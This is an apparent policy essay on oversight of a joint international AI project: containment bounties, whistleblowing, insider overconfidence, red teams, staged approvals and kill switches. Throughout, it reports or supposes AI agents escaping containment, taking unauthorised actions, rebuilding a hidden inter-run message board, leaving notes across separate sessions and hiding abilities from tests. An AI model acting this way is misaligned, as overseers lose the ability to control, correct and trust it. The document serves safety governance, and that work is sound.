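A joint project could build a copy of its containment system around a weaker model and pay anyone who broke out or got past the monitors. The review board should decide which flaws earn a reward, since the developers would have reason to reject embarrassing ones. Rewards would work badly for finding a model's hidden aims, because an outsider who suspected them might have no way to prove they exist.

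### Disclosure by staff

The project's employees may already know what an outsider would need months to discover, but they have to be free to speak. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. California has since barred frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. But a joint project would classify a great deal of information, and a state law cannot authorise anyone to reveal it.

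Secrecy also reduces the number of people who know enough to report a problem. If 50 employees know about a dangerous fault and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 92 per cent. If the project divides its work so that only five know, the chance falls to 23 per cent, and managers can more easily guess who reported it.

Reports should go straight to the review board, because officials in between may stop them. In 2019, an American intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. An inspector general judged the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks.

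An employee who reports to the board might break the secrecy laws of both her own country and the host country, so the treaty would also have to commit every member not to prosecute anyone for such a report. The project would probably have legal immunity, as CERN does, so an employee who lost her job would need an independent tribunal to hear her case.

Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, which is a good reason to send the details to people with clearance rather than to newspapers. But a board could ignore a report without anyone outside knowing. Employees should therefore have a right like METR's under its agreement with Anthropic. If the board has not answered an employee's objection before the states vote, the employee could announce that the objection exists and name the published claim it affects, without revealing the secret information behind it.

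## Overconfidence among insiders

Protecting employees who report dangers helps only if somebody inside the project thinks there is a danger. The developers of the run at 10^28 FLOP might all sincerely believe it is safe and all be wrong. There is an argument that a joint project would drift towards this:

1. People who expect the project to succeed are more likely to join it.
2. People who come to doubt it are more likely to leave.
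3. Those who remain rely on the same tests, briefings and colleagues.
4. Their careers depend on further progress.
5. With no rival, nobody else's results show them a mistake.

The project's estimate of the risk would then be too low, and few people inside would notice.

The average risk estimate inside the project can fall substantially because of who joins and who leaves, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 researchers are qualified to work on the project. Half of them put the chance that a scaling step ends in catastrophe at 1 per cent, and half put it at 20 per cent, so the average is 10.5 per cent. If 400 of the optimists join but only 100 of the pessimists, the average inside the project is 4.8 per cent. If half of those pessimists later resign, it falls to 3.1 per cent.

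Most of this already happens in competing companies. *Principles for the AGI Race* describes Saunders's three years on OpenAI's alignment teams. He and several colleagues pressed the company to promise not to release models at its two highest levels of risk unless it could lower that risk. OpenAI made the promise, but many, perhaps all, of the people who had argued for it later left. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation drew wide attention to AI safety in September 2026. Resignations are weak evidence on their own, since people leave for many reasons and others with the same doubts may stay.

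Only the lack of a rival's results depends entirely on having no competitors. Rivals do sometimes expose mistakes. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to train larger models. Two years later, DeepMind showed that the amount of data should grow about as fast as model size, and its Chinchilla model outperformed a model four times its size. But companies have a commercial reason to improve training methods and much less reason to look for errors in each other's safety work, so the nine would lose less correction by rivals than it seems.

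A monopoly would also limit what doubters can do. Some former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, but if the nine ban frontier training outside the joint project, nobody who leaves it can start a more cautious competitor in their territory. Doubters might therefore stay, and the project would keep their knowledge, but they would have good reason to keep quiet. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to correct the project's staff. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the plan's authors opposed limits on what researchers may tell each other, partly because such limits would make people worse at judging AI risks and safety cases.

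### Whether competition is worse

The opposing argument is that competition produces overconfidence and haste, so ending it could improve judgement. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments afraid of a rival's dominance now believe that removing safeguards will make them more secure. *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo's group, says the industry "has convinced itself" that it can work out how to control superintelligence on the fly. The group suspects that the heads of the leading companies see the danger but go ahead because each considers himself the lesser evil.

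To justify racing, a developer's staff must believe that the world is better off if they win, so they are inclined to overrate their own safety work and underrate everyone else's. They may also imagine a close race where there isn't one, which Saunders calls racing "your own shadow". Even if every developer's estimate of the risk is unbiased, the developer with the lowest estimate will tend to scale first.

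According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present race conditions, but puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at 15 per cent. Much of that difference would come from having more time. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly argued before a US–China meeting in September 2026 that safety work lacks time most of all, because of economic and geopolitical pressure.

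Haste is a different fault from overconfidence, though, because a developer in a hurry may know the risk and accept it. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards stock market listings while admitting that they could lose control of their systems. Ending the race would remove a reason to accept that risk, but it would not correct a developer's underestimate of it.

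An accurate estimate also matters more to a project that can wait. A racing company that accepts a 10 per cent risk will go ahead whether it estimates the risk at 3 per cent or 8. The nine might set a limit of 0.4 per cent. If the developers then estimated 0.3 per cent when the right figure was 3, the nine would approve a run they should refuse. Ending competition could still improve the developers' judgement if they used the time to look for their own mistakes, though budgets, deadlines and national prestige can rush a monopoly too.

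### How well experts judge their own uncertainty

Physicists usually publish a measurement with a margin of error, which can be used to calculate a range that should contain the true value 98 per cent of the time. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2012, a reprint of their 1986 paper) compared older measurements with later, more accurate ones. For 306 estimates of particle properties, the later value fell outside the 98 per cent range 7 per cent of the time, instead of the expected 2 per cent. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share outside the range was between 7 and 57 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent.

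For example, the accepted value for the speed of light in 1929 was 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4, which is close to today's 299,792. By 1941 it was 299,776 with the same margin, because several laboratories had agreed on a figure about 17 too low. One likely reason is that experimenters stop looking for errors once they get the answer they expect.

These physicists worked in many laboratories and had no obvious reason to want a higher or lower value. Experts can therefore be overconfident even when they have rivals, and even without wishful thinking.

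The table adds three estimates by people who did have a stake in the result.

| What experts estimated | Their estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Physical constants | 2% of later values outside the range | 7% to 57% outside |
| Yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, 1954 | 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8 | 15 megatons |
| Loss of a space shuttle, by NASA's managers | 1 in 100,000 launches | 2 losses in 135 launches |
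| Loss of a space shuttle, by engineers | About 1 in 100 launches | 2 losses in 135 launches |

Plous notes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that the managers' figure was NASA's official estimate before the loss of *Challenger*. Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the accident, reported the engineers' estimate, which was much higher. The chance of losing at least two shuttles in 135 launches was about 39 per cent by the engineers' estimate and less than one in a million by the managers'.

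Bravo and the shuttle are famous because the estimates failed, so they don't show how often experts' estimates fail. Henrion and Fischhoff's figures are better evidence of that, because they counted the good estimates as well as the bad ones. The shuttle can also support either side of the argument about competition, because NASA was the only American agency that launched astronauts but competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch satellites.

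The better shuttle estimate also came from insiders, so the nine should privately ask the project's engineers for their own figures instead of relying on a number the director has approved. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that would help. A representative would speak for the objector, who could stay anonymous, and the project would have to record and resolve the objection.

A comment under the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) reviews research on overconfidence and concludes that no mathematical correction works consistently, but that some psychological methods might help a lot. An example of a mathematical correction is treating every 2 per cent chance of a surprise as 14 per cent. One psychological method asks people to divide 100 per cent among all the possible outcomes, from the lowest to the highest, which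 makes them think about the extremes. The nine could use it when they ask how capable the successor will be.

### What a gap in expectations can show

AI experts expect more from the technology than the public does. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, experts expected generative AI to assist 80 per cent of US work hours by 2030, while the American public expected 10 per cent. Among experts, 73 per cent were positive about AI's effects on jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the public. Both groups, however, expected AI to hurt elections and personal relationships.

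A gap does not show who is right, because the experts may know more from studying the technology closely, or the field may attract people who already expect rapid progress. These answers also don't show how safe the experts think AI is, since someone who expects very powerful AI may be more worried about it than someone who doesn't.

Specialists are sometimes nearer the truth than worried outsiders. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an October 2005 survey of public health and technology experts on how likely the H5N1 bird flu virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts put the probability at around 10 per cent, and the technology experts put it higher. The virus did not start spreading efficiently between people in that time. One outcome is little evidence about a probability, but the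 nine can't assume that the most alarmed group is the best calibrated.

### Flawed approvals under Plan A

Kokotajlo's group expects overconfidence even where many developers work in the open. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* describes several of the scenarios in *Plan A* in which the agreement fails. The monitoring works in these scenarios, but the people in charge explain away its findings. Regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee. Officials are too ready to believe that their own work has succeeded, so they underrate the dangers in a safety case and accept it. In another scenario, a leader decides to scale ahead of everyone else and dares other countries to prevent it.

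These are imagined cases, so they can't show how common such mistakes would be. But Plan A says officials could approve a bad safety case even with several competing companies and public research. If that is right, giving the joint project a rival would not be enough to prevent overconfidence.

The essay proposes that officials adopt a code of conduct, which includes telling the truth even when it hurts their own interests and repairing the harm they cause. This might get a regulator to admit doubts she is hiding, but it wouldn't correct her overconfidence. Lie detectors, which become reliable by 2037 in the scenario in *Plan A by AI 2040*, have the same weakness, because an official who sincerely believes a bad safety case would pass.

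In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects people who work on alignment with the help of AIs to converge on wrong answers. Soares thinks the honest conclusion would probably be to "back off" from superintelligence, and that people are unlikely to listen. Any remedy for overconfidence has to address the possibility that every team shares the same mistaken assumptions.

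### Forecasts with a score

Weather forecasters are unusually well calibrated. When they give a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 30 per cent of the time. They make many forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. The nine could imitate this by having developers, critics and delegates forecast dozens of results before each scaling step, such as the successor's score on a hacking test or the share of planted sabotage that a monitor will catch.

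A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)^2, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower average scores are better. Someone who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Ranges can be checked even more simply, by counting the results that fall outside them, and 50 ranges are enough to reveal the overconfidence typical of Henrion and Fischhoff's smaller sets. Suppose the developers give a 98 per cent range for each of 50 test results, and their errors are independent. If the ranges are well calibrated, four or more results will fall outside them only about 2 per cent of the time. If each result has a 14 per cent chance of falling outside, four or more will do so 93 per cent of the time. The nine could agree in advance that if four or more results fall outside, the developers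 must leave a wider margin in their next application.

Practice and training can improve such forecasts. In tournaments that an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, about an hour's training improved people's Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent.

Forecasting scores are far less informative about catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of each scaling step at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. After ten safe steps, the evidence favours the optimist by only 1.09 to 1. The same difficulty arose in a 2022 forecasting tournament, where the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records gave 0.38 per cent. When the organisers checked the short-term questions three years later, they found no clear link between accuracy on those questions and views about extinction.

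Forecasters can also share a mistaken assumption for years without it lowering their scores. If they all expect test scores to follow the past trend, and a successor hid its abilities well enough to match that trend, all their forecasts would score very well.

### A team paid to refute the case

The nine could also employ people to look for flaws in the developers' safety case. This team would write the opposing risk case that Clymer and colleagues recommend to counter confirmation bias. As permanent staff, they could know the systems better than external reviewers. Their pay and promotion should depend on flaws that the review board upholds, so that they gain nothing by listing trivial complaints. They should report to the board, not to the project's director. Saunders was uncomfortable that OpenAI's safety advisers could only make recommendations, which the chief executive could overrule.

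Experiments moderately support this idea. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk reviewed studies of group decision-making and found that a devil's advocate generally led to better decisions than an expert's advice alone. But in 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues found that people who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than people told to disagree. The nine should therefore recruit some critics who already doubt the project, including former staff who resigned over safety. That would also partly undo the selection that made the project too optimistic.

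The critics need good access as well. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The exercise was easier than real work in one respect, because every team knew there was something to find.

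The review board could measure the critics' skill by planting errors in practice cases. If the critics find 16 of 20 planted errors, they catch about 80 per cent. If they also find eight real errors in the developers' case, it probably contained about ten, so about two remain. But the board can only plant errors that somebody has already thought of. If the developers, the critics and the board all misunderstand how a model acquires its aims, the critics could find all 20 planted errors and still miss the most important flaw.

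### Two laboratories

American nuclear weapons designers have worked without full tests since 1992, so they need other ways to find their mistakes. Every year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces each report on whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether a test is needed. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design the nuclear explosives, review each other's weapons as part of this process. By law, each director must also have a "red team" challenge the laboratory's assessments, and the cabinet secretaries who receive the reports must pass them to the president unchanged.

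The arrangement has merit because each laboratory has the skill to find faults in the other's work and takes some professional pride in doing so. But nobody knows how accurate the verdicts are, because nobody has checked them by testing a weapon. When the laboratories could still test, having two of them did not make either well calibrated. Los Alamos's Bravo device exploded with two and a half times its expected yield. Five weeks later, Livermore tested a device that it expected to yield about 1 megaton, and it yielded 0.11.

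In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried a smaller version of this by testing each other's public models and publishing the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were more likely than its own to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude often refused to answer factual questions when it was unsure. The exercise showed that rivals can cooperate on testing, but neither company was deciding whether the other could train its next model.

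A joint project with two laboratories could use the overlap between their reviews to estimate how many flaws both had missed. Suppose one laboratory finds 12 flaws in a safety case, the other finds 10, and 8 appear in both reviews. The second laboratory has found two thirds of the flaws that the first found, so its 10 are probably about two thirds of the total, which would be 15. Together they have found 14, so about one remains.

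This works only if the laboratories search independently. Laboratories that think alike will find the same flaws, so the estimate of how many remain will be too low, and it will leave out any kind of flaw that none of them can recognise. A laboratory can be overconfident in its own results for a similar reason. Youden's *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961) observed that physicists often based their margins of error on repeated measurements under one laboratory's carefully controlled conditions. Repetition cannot reveal a fault that affects every measurement in the same way.

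Two laboratories would also cost more, expose the project's secrets to more people, and might race each other. The nine could reduce the risk of a race by deciding in advance which laboratory will train the next model and rewarding the other for the flaws it finds.

Laboratories agreed on an incorrect speed of light until the late 1940s, when Louis Essen in Britain exposed the error with a different method, measuring microwaves inside a metal cavity. The nine would likewise learn most from a second laboratory that relied on different assumptions, for instance by building another type of model or trying to align it in another way. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own team, because nobody knows which will succeed, but would let the teams merge if one direction looked especially promising. Even then, the nine should keep at least one team separate, although its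 methods may lag behind and its findings may be less relevant to the model that the developers want to train.

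## Staged approvals and emergency halts

Reviewers know least about a new model before its training starts. Nobody can score the developers' forecasts until there is a partly trained model to test, and a second laboratory might find a flaw in the developers' reasoning three weeks into the 10^28 FLOP run. If the nine have approved the whole run in one vote, they have no later decision in which to use this evidence. Approval before the run is still necessary. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that regulators will move gradually towards requiring it. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need permission, as they do for rocket launches.

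Dividing the approval can also make an otherwise unacceptable run acceptable. Suppose the nine see a 5 per cent chance that the successor is dangerous, and their limit is 1 per cent, so they would have to refuse the whole run. But suppose also that the successor could do no serious harm in the first fifth of its training, and that tests at that point would expose a dangerous model nine times out of ten. If the nine approve the first fifth, and the rest only if the model passes the tests, the risk falls to 0.5 per cent. Dividing the approval does not reduce the risk if the model hides its abilities from the tests.

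An approval is conditional if it ends when a stated condition fails, for instance when someone connects the data centre to the internet. A time-limited approval ends on a certain date, or at a certain amount of compute, unless the board renews it. The board can withdraw a revocable approval because of new evidence, even if the developers have kept every condition. The approval for the successor should have all three features and specify what the developers may change during the run. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, developers would submit their training code beforehand, and the technical body would approve small modifications they could make during the run.

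### Four checkpoints

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four kinds of checkpoint in a single model's lifecycle. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

| Checkpoint | What the board can newly examine | What could go wrong next |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Plans, forecasts and tests of the earlier model | Unexpected abilities appear during training |
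| After pre-training | The trained but unrefined model | Post-training brings out further abilities or harmful aims |
| Before internal use | The finished model | The model sabotages the research it helps with |
| Before each new permission | The model's record at work | The model misuses its new access |

At each stage, the technical teams would present a new safety case, including a plan for emergencies, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept the case. If the teams could not make the case, the project would stop there. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks such pauses are likely, because developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a watertight safety case for them.

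Suppose the board wrongly refuses 10 per cent of safe requests. Over four checkpoints, about 34 per cent of safe projects would be refused at least once. That is tolerable if the developers can come back with better evidence. An unsafe project would need the board's approval four times, though a single mistaken assumption could lead the board to approve it every time.

The list has no checkpoint during pre-training, which falls entirely between the first and the second. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that developers report test results whenever effective compute grows by a set factor, and the nine governments should make each report a checkpoint. The governments cannot vote every few weeks, but they could vote before pre-training and before internal use, and leave the checks in between to the board. The board could stop the run early but could not extend it beyond what the governments had approved.

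### How large a step should be

Suppose the run takes 100 days at a steady pace. The successor passes its predecessor's 10^27 FLOP on day 10 and trains beyond that level for the remaining 90 days. The companies' testing intervals would produce very different numbers of stops in those 90 days.

| Test after each increase of | Stops before the end of the run |
|---|---|
| 2 times | Days 20, 40 and 80 |
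| 4 times | Day 40 |
| 6 times | Day 60 |

These dates would come sooner with better algorithms. If its algorithms got three times as much from each operation, the successor would match its predecessor on day 3 and reach the first doubling on day 7. The full run would use thirty times as much effective compute as the predecessor's run.

Frequent stops limit how far the project can overshoot. If dangerous abilities appear at some unknown amount of compute during a tenfold step, a project that tests at every doubling will pass that point by at most a factor of two before its next test, while one that tests only at the end could pass it by a factor of nearly ten. Each stop also lets the project correct its forecast before errors build up. A tenfold step is about 3.3 doublings, so the typical error over an uncorrected step is about 1.8 times the error for one doubling if the errors are independent,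 and 3.3 times if they all have the same cause.

Small steps provide less evidence about changes in kind. For example, three uneventful doublings of compute would not show what happens when the model first becomes able to recognise a test. A half-trained model can also look weaker than it is, because post-training brings out hidden abilities, so testers should post-train a copy at each stop before testing it. Training separate finished models at two, four and eight times 10^27 FLOP would be more informative, but together they would use 1.4 times as much compute as the main run.

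Training has to stop while the board deliberates. If a review takes 30 days and the run continues, the board rules on the day-20 model on day 50, when the model has already passed the next doubling. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls it "review debt" when developers move on before anyone has properly assessed the uncertainties and incidents of the previous stage. The paper calls for developers to publish how long each model took to build, how long outsiders took to check it, and a rule set in advance for what reviewers must finish before the next step. Three 30-day reviews would lengthen the nine's run from 100 days to 190, a delay that a project without rivals can accept.

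### Who can stop and who can restart

Since a mistaken halt is much easier to undo than a mistaken decision to continue, many people should be able to stop a run, but only a large majority should be able to restart it. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the first half of this rule from Toyota, where any worker on the assembly line can pull a cord to stop production. Any technical employee could order a designated colleague to halt the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

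The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If the teams found the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The table compares this procedure with the powers in the two international plans.

| Who can stop | How long the halt lasts | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Any technical employee, under Hastings-Woodhouse | An hour, or longer with more senior approval | The board accepts a new safety case, by supermajority |
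| The Director-General, under Scher and colleagues, by lowering a threshold | Up to 30 days | The old threshold returns unless the council keeps the new one |
| Any founding government, under Forethought's plan, with a kill switch | No fixed limit | Six of the nine agree to decrypt the weights |

The Director-General's power is the broadest, since it covers every developer and extends to the size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research. But 30 days may be too short for an emergency limit. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An emergency limit imposed in May would have lapsed by the end of June. This is another reason to keep emergency limits in force until every council member votes to end them.

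The last row of the table combines two of MacAskill's proposals. Besides the switches, he wants the project to encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and divide them among the founders so that two thirds must agree before anyone can use them. If the system encrypted the weights again whenever a run stopped, one government could halt training, but six would have to agree to restart it.

The switches are harder to arrange. Hastings-Woodhouse wants data centres with no outside connection, which rules out shutting them down from abroad. MacAskill's plan would put half of the compute in the United States. To be able to halt it, the other eight countries would need their own officers inside each building, or chips that stop unless officials from several countries regularly enter new codes.

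Whatever the arrangement, the nine should test it before they need it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and want independent observers at the test. Warnings must also travel quickly. An American system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, cut the time for reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Officials still hold drills for it, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying them.

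Some halts should be automatic, so that they do not depend on someone having the courage to order them. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, as they did four times in March 2020. The nine could likewise set a test score or a number of blocked network requests at which training stops, though training, unlike trading, should not restart automatically.

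### Resuming too early

Companies halted training several times in 2026. OpenAI paused some runs in August, according to *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, although it had said it wouldn't need to pause if its safeguards were followed (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). In September, OpenAI paused a second time after its agents escaped again. The security upgrades it had made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

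These cases show that developers can stop but may misjudge whether they have fixed the problem. In the earlier incident, OpenAI had wiped a message board that its agents were using to communicate between runs. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

The bar for resuming should therefore be higher than the bar for stopping. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggests that a model that fails its tests should have to pass a harder and more varied set before work resumes. It also suggests pausing work on similar models, since they may share the fault. For the nine, that could include the present model.

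A pause can also lead to a sudden jump in ability. Researchers barred from training the large model can keep improving algorithms with small ones, and Alaga and Schuett warn that all the improvements could take effect at once when training resumes. Before resuming, the developers should recalculate the next step in effective compute and shorten it if their algorithms have improved.

### Abuse, sabotage and false alarms

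The unilateralist's curse applies to stopping a run as well as to starting one, so if anyone can halt a run, somebody will often halt a safe one. A halt by one person or government should therefore be short unless others support it. Short halts cause little delay, since a hundred one-hour halts would add about four days to a 100-day run.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could delay the project by halting runs. The project could instead only let staff request a halt, which the compliance team would review quickly, but that might be too slow if a model could escape control within hours or even minutes. She considers immediate authority the most cautious choice, and expects that requiring senior approval to extend a halt beyond an hour would limit sabotage. The nine could also bar anyone from halting a run twice on the same facts, so that an employee cannot renew a halt every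 hour.

Governments have more to gain from abusing a halt. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critic pointed out that a country could use Plan A's power to destroy data centres for reasons unrelated to safety. China might do so if it thought its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. A government could threaten less damage with a switch that stops the machines but preserves the weights. The nine could require a government that uses its switch to publish its reasons within a day, and let the board end the halt by supermajority if the reasons had nothing to do with safety. But if one member tried to seize a data centre, the other governments should be able to keep it shut.

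False alarms also wear down people's attention, a danger Alaga and Schuett compare to the boy who cried wolf. The board could reduce it by recording whether each halt turned out to be a false alarm and correcting tests that keep producing them. It should not punish employees for honest mistakes, because others would then hesitate to report something strange.

### How approvals drift

Each checkpoint gives developers another chance to talk themselves into continuing. By day 80, they can say that four fifths of the money has gone and only a little more would finish the model. The low cost of finishing is a reasonable budget consideration, but it does not make the model safer. Alaga and Schuett relay advice that developers should avoid promising release dates and should plan other uses for their computers in case of a pause. If a halted run leaves thousands of chips idle, the pressure to resume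 will be much greater.

Standards can also slip a little at a time. Suppose the board accepts a model if its rate of misbehaviour is no more than 20 per cent higher than at the last checkpoint. After ten checkpoints, it could have accepted a rate six times the original. The board should therefore compare each model with a fixed starting point. It should also set a risk budget for the whole run and deduct the estimated risk of each stage of training, so that many small risks cannot add up unnoticed.

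A threshold is most tempting to revise just after a model has crossed it. The design of the space shuttle's booster seals allowed for no erosion. Seals showed erosion as early as 1981, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and managers came to treat some erosion as acceptable. In January 1986 a seal failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

A vague threshold makes this easier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's promise to "pause development when necessary" for not specifying what would trigger the pause. The nine should write each trigger as a number or an observable event. As with the limit on risk, they should loosen a threshold only for later runs, but they should be free to tighten one at once. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that written rules still require someone to judge whether a condition is met.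 They would have an independent supervisor verify this and publish every override.

### The run from start to finish

Suppose the nine put this into practice. They allow a total risk of 1 in 1,000 for pre-training. The developers apply for the full 10^28 FLOP, with a case that treats the successor as hostile and relies on containment. The review board, where six of its nine members must agree, finds the forecast convincing for the first doubling or two but not for a tenfold increase. It therefore clears only the run to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the next stretch will follow if the tests go well. Seven governments vote in favour. Their approval covers at most 4 × 10^27 FLOP and expires after six months.

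On day 20, training stops for the first review. The results fall within the forecasts, and the board approves the next stretch. It has now deducted a total of 3 in 10,000 from the risk budget for the two stretches.

On the thirty-third day of training, an engineer notices that copies of the model are leaving notes for one another in test sessions that are supposed to be separate. She calls the duty officer, who stops the run. The developers blame a software fault and want to patch it and restart that evening. The board refuses because a hasty patch can teach a model to hide the behaviour, a danger Hastings-Woodhouse also raises. It extends the halt and stops the current model from working on its successor's training code.

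The nine-week investigation finds that the notes were harmless but deliberate, and that the successor is already as good at hacking as the developers expected it to be at 8 × 10^27 FLOP. The developers apply to continue the run to 4 × 10^27 FLOP, but only five board members agree, so it stays stopped.

The developers then rebuild the barriers between sessions, and outsiders spend a month trying to get through them. By now the governments' approval has expired, so a new application needs both votes. The board approves it seven to two, and the governments approve it six to three. The board deducts another 3 in 10,000, leaving 4 in 10,000.

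Training reaches 4 × 10^27 FLOP without further trouble. The board's risk team estimates the risk from the next doubling at 2 in 1,000, five times what remains in the risk budget. The developers point out that they have already used 40 per cent of the planned compute. The board still refuses to approve the doubling, and the chips go to the medical research that the nine had planned for them.

The successor has been trained with four times its predecessor's compute instead of ten times. After two more safety cases, one before post-training and one before internal use, the board and the governments let it work on alignment research inside the sealed data centre. They do not let it write training code, and the board turns down a request to connect it to the internet. The project has to switch the model off after six months unless the board and the governments renew the permission.
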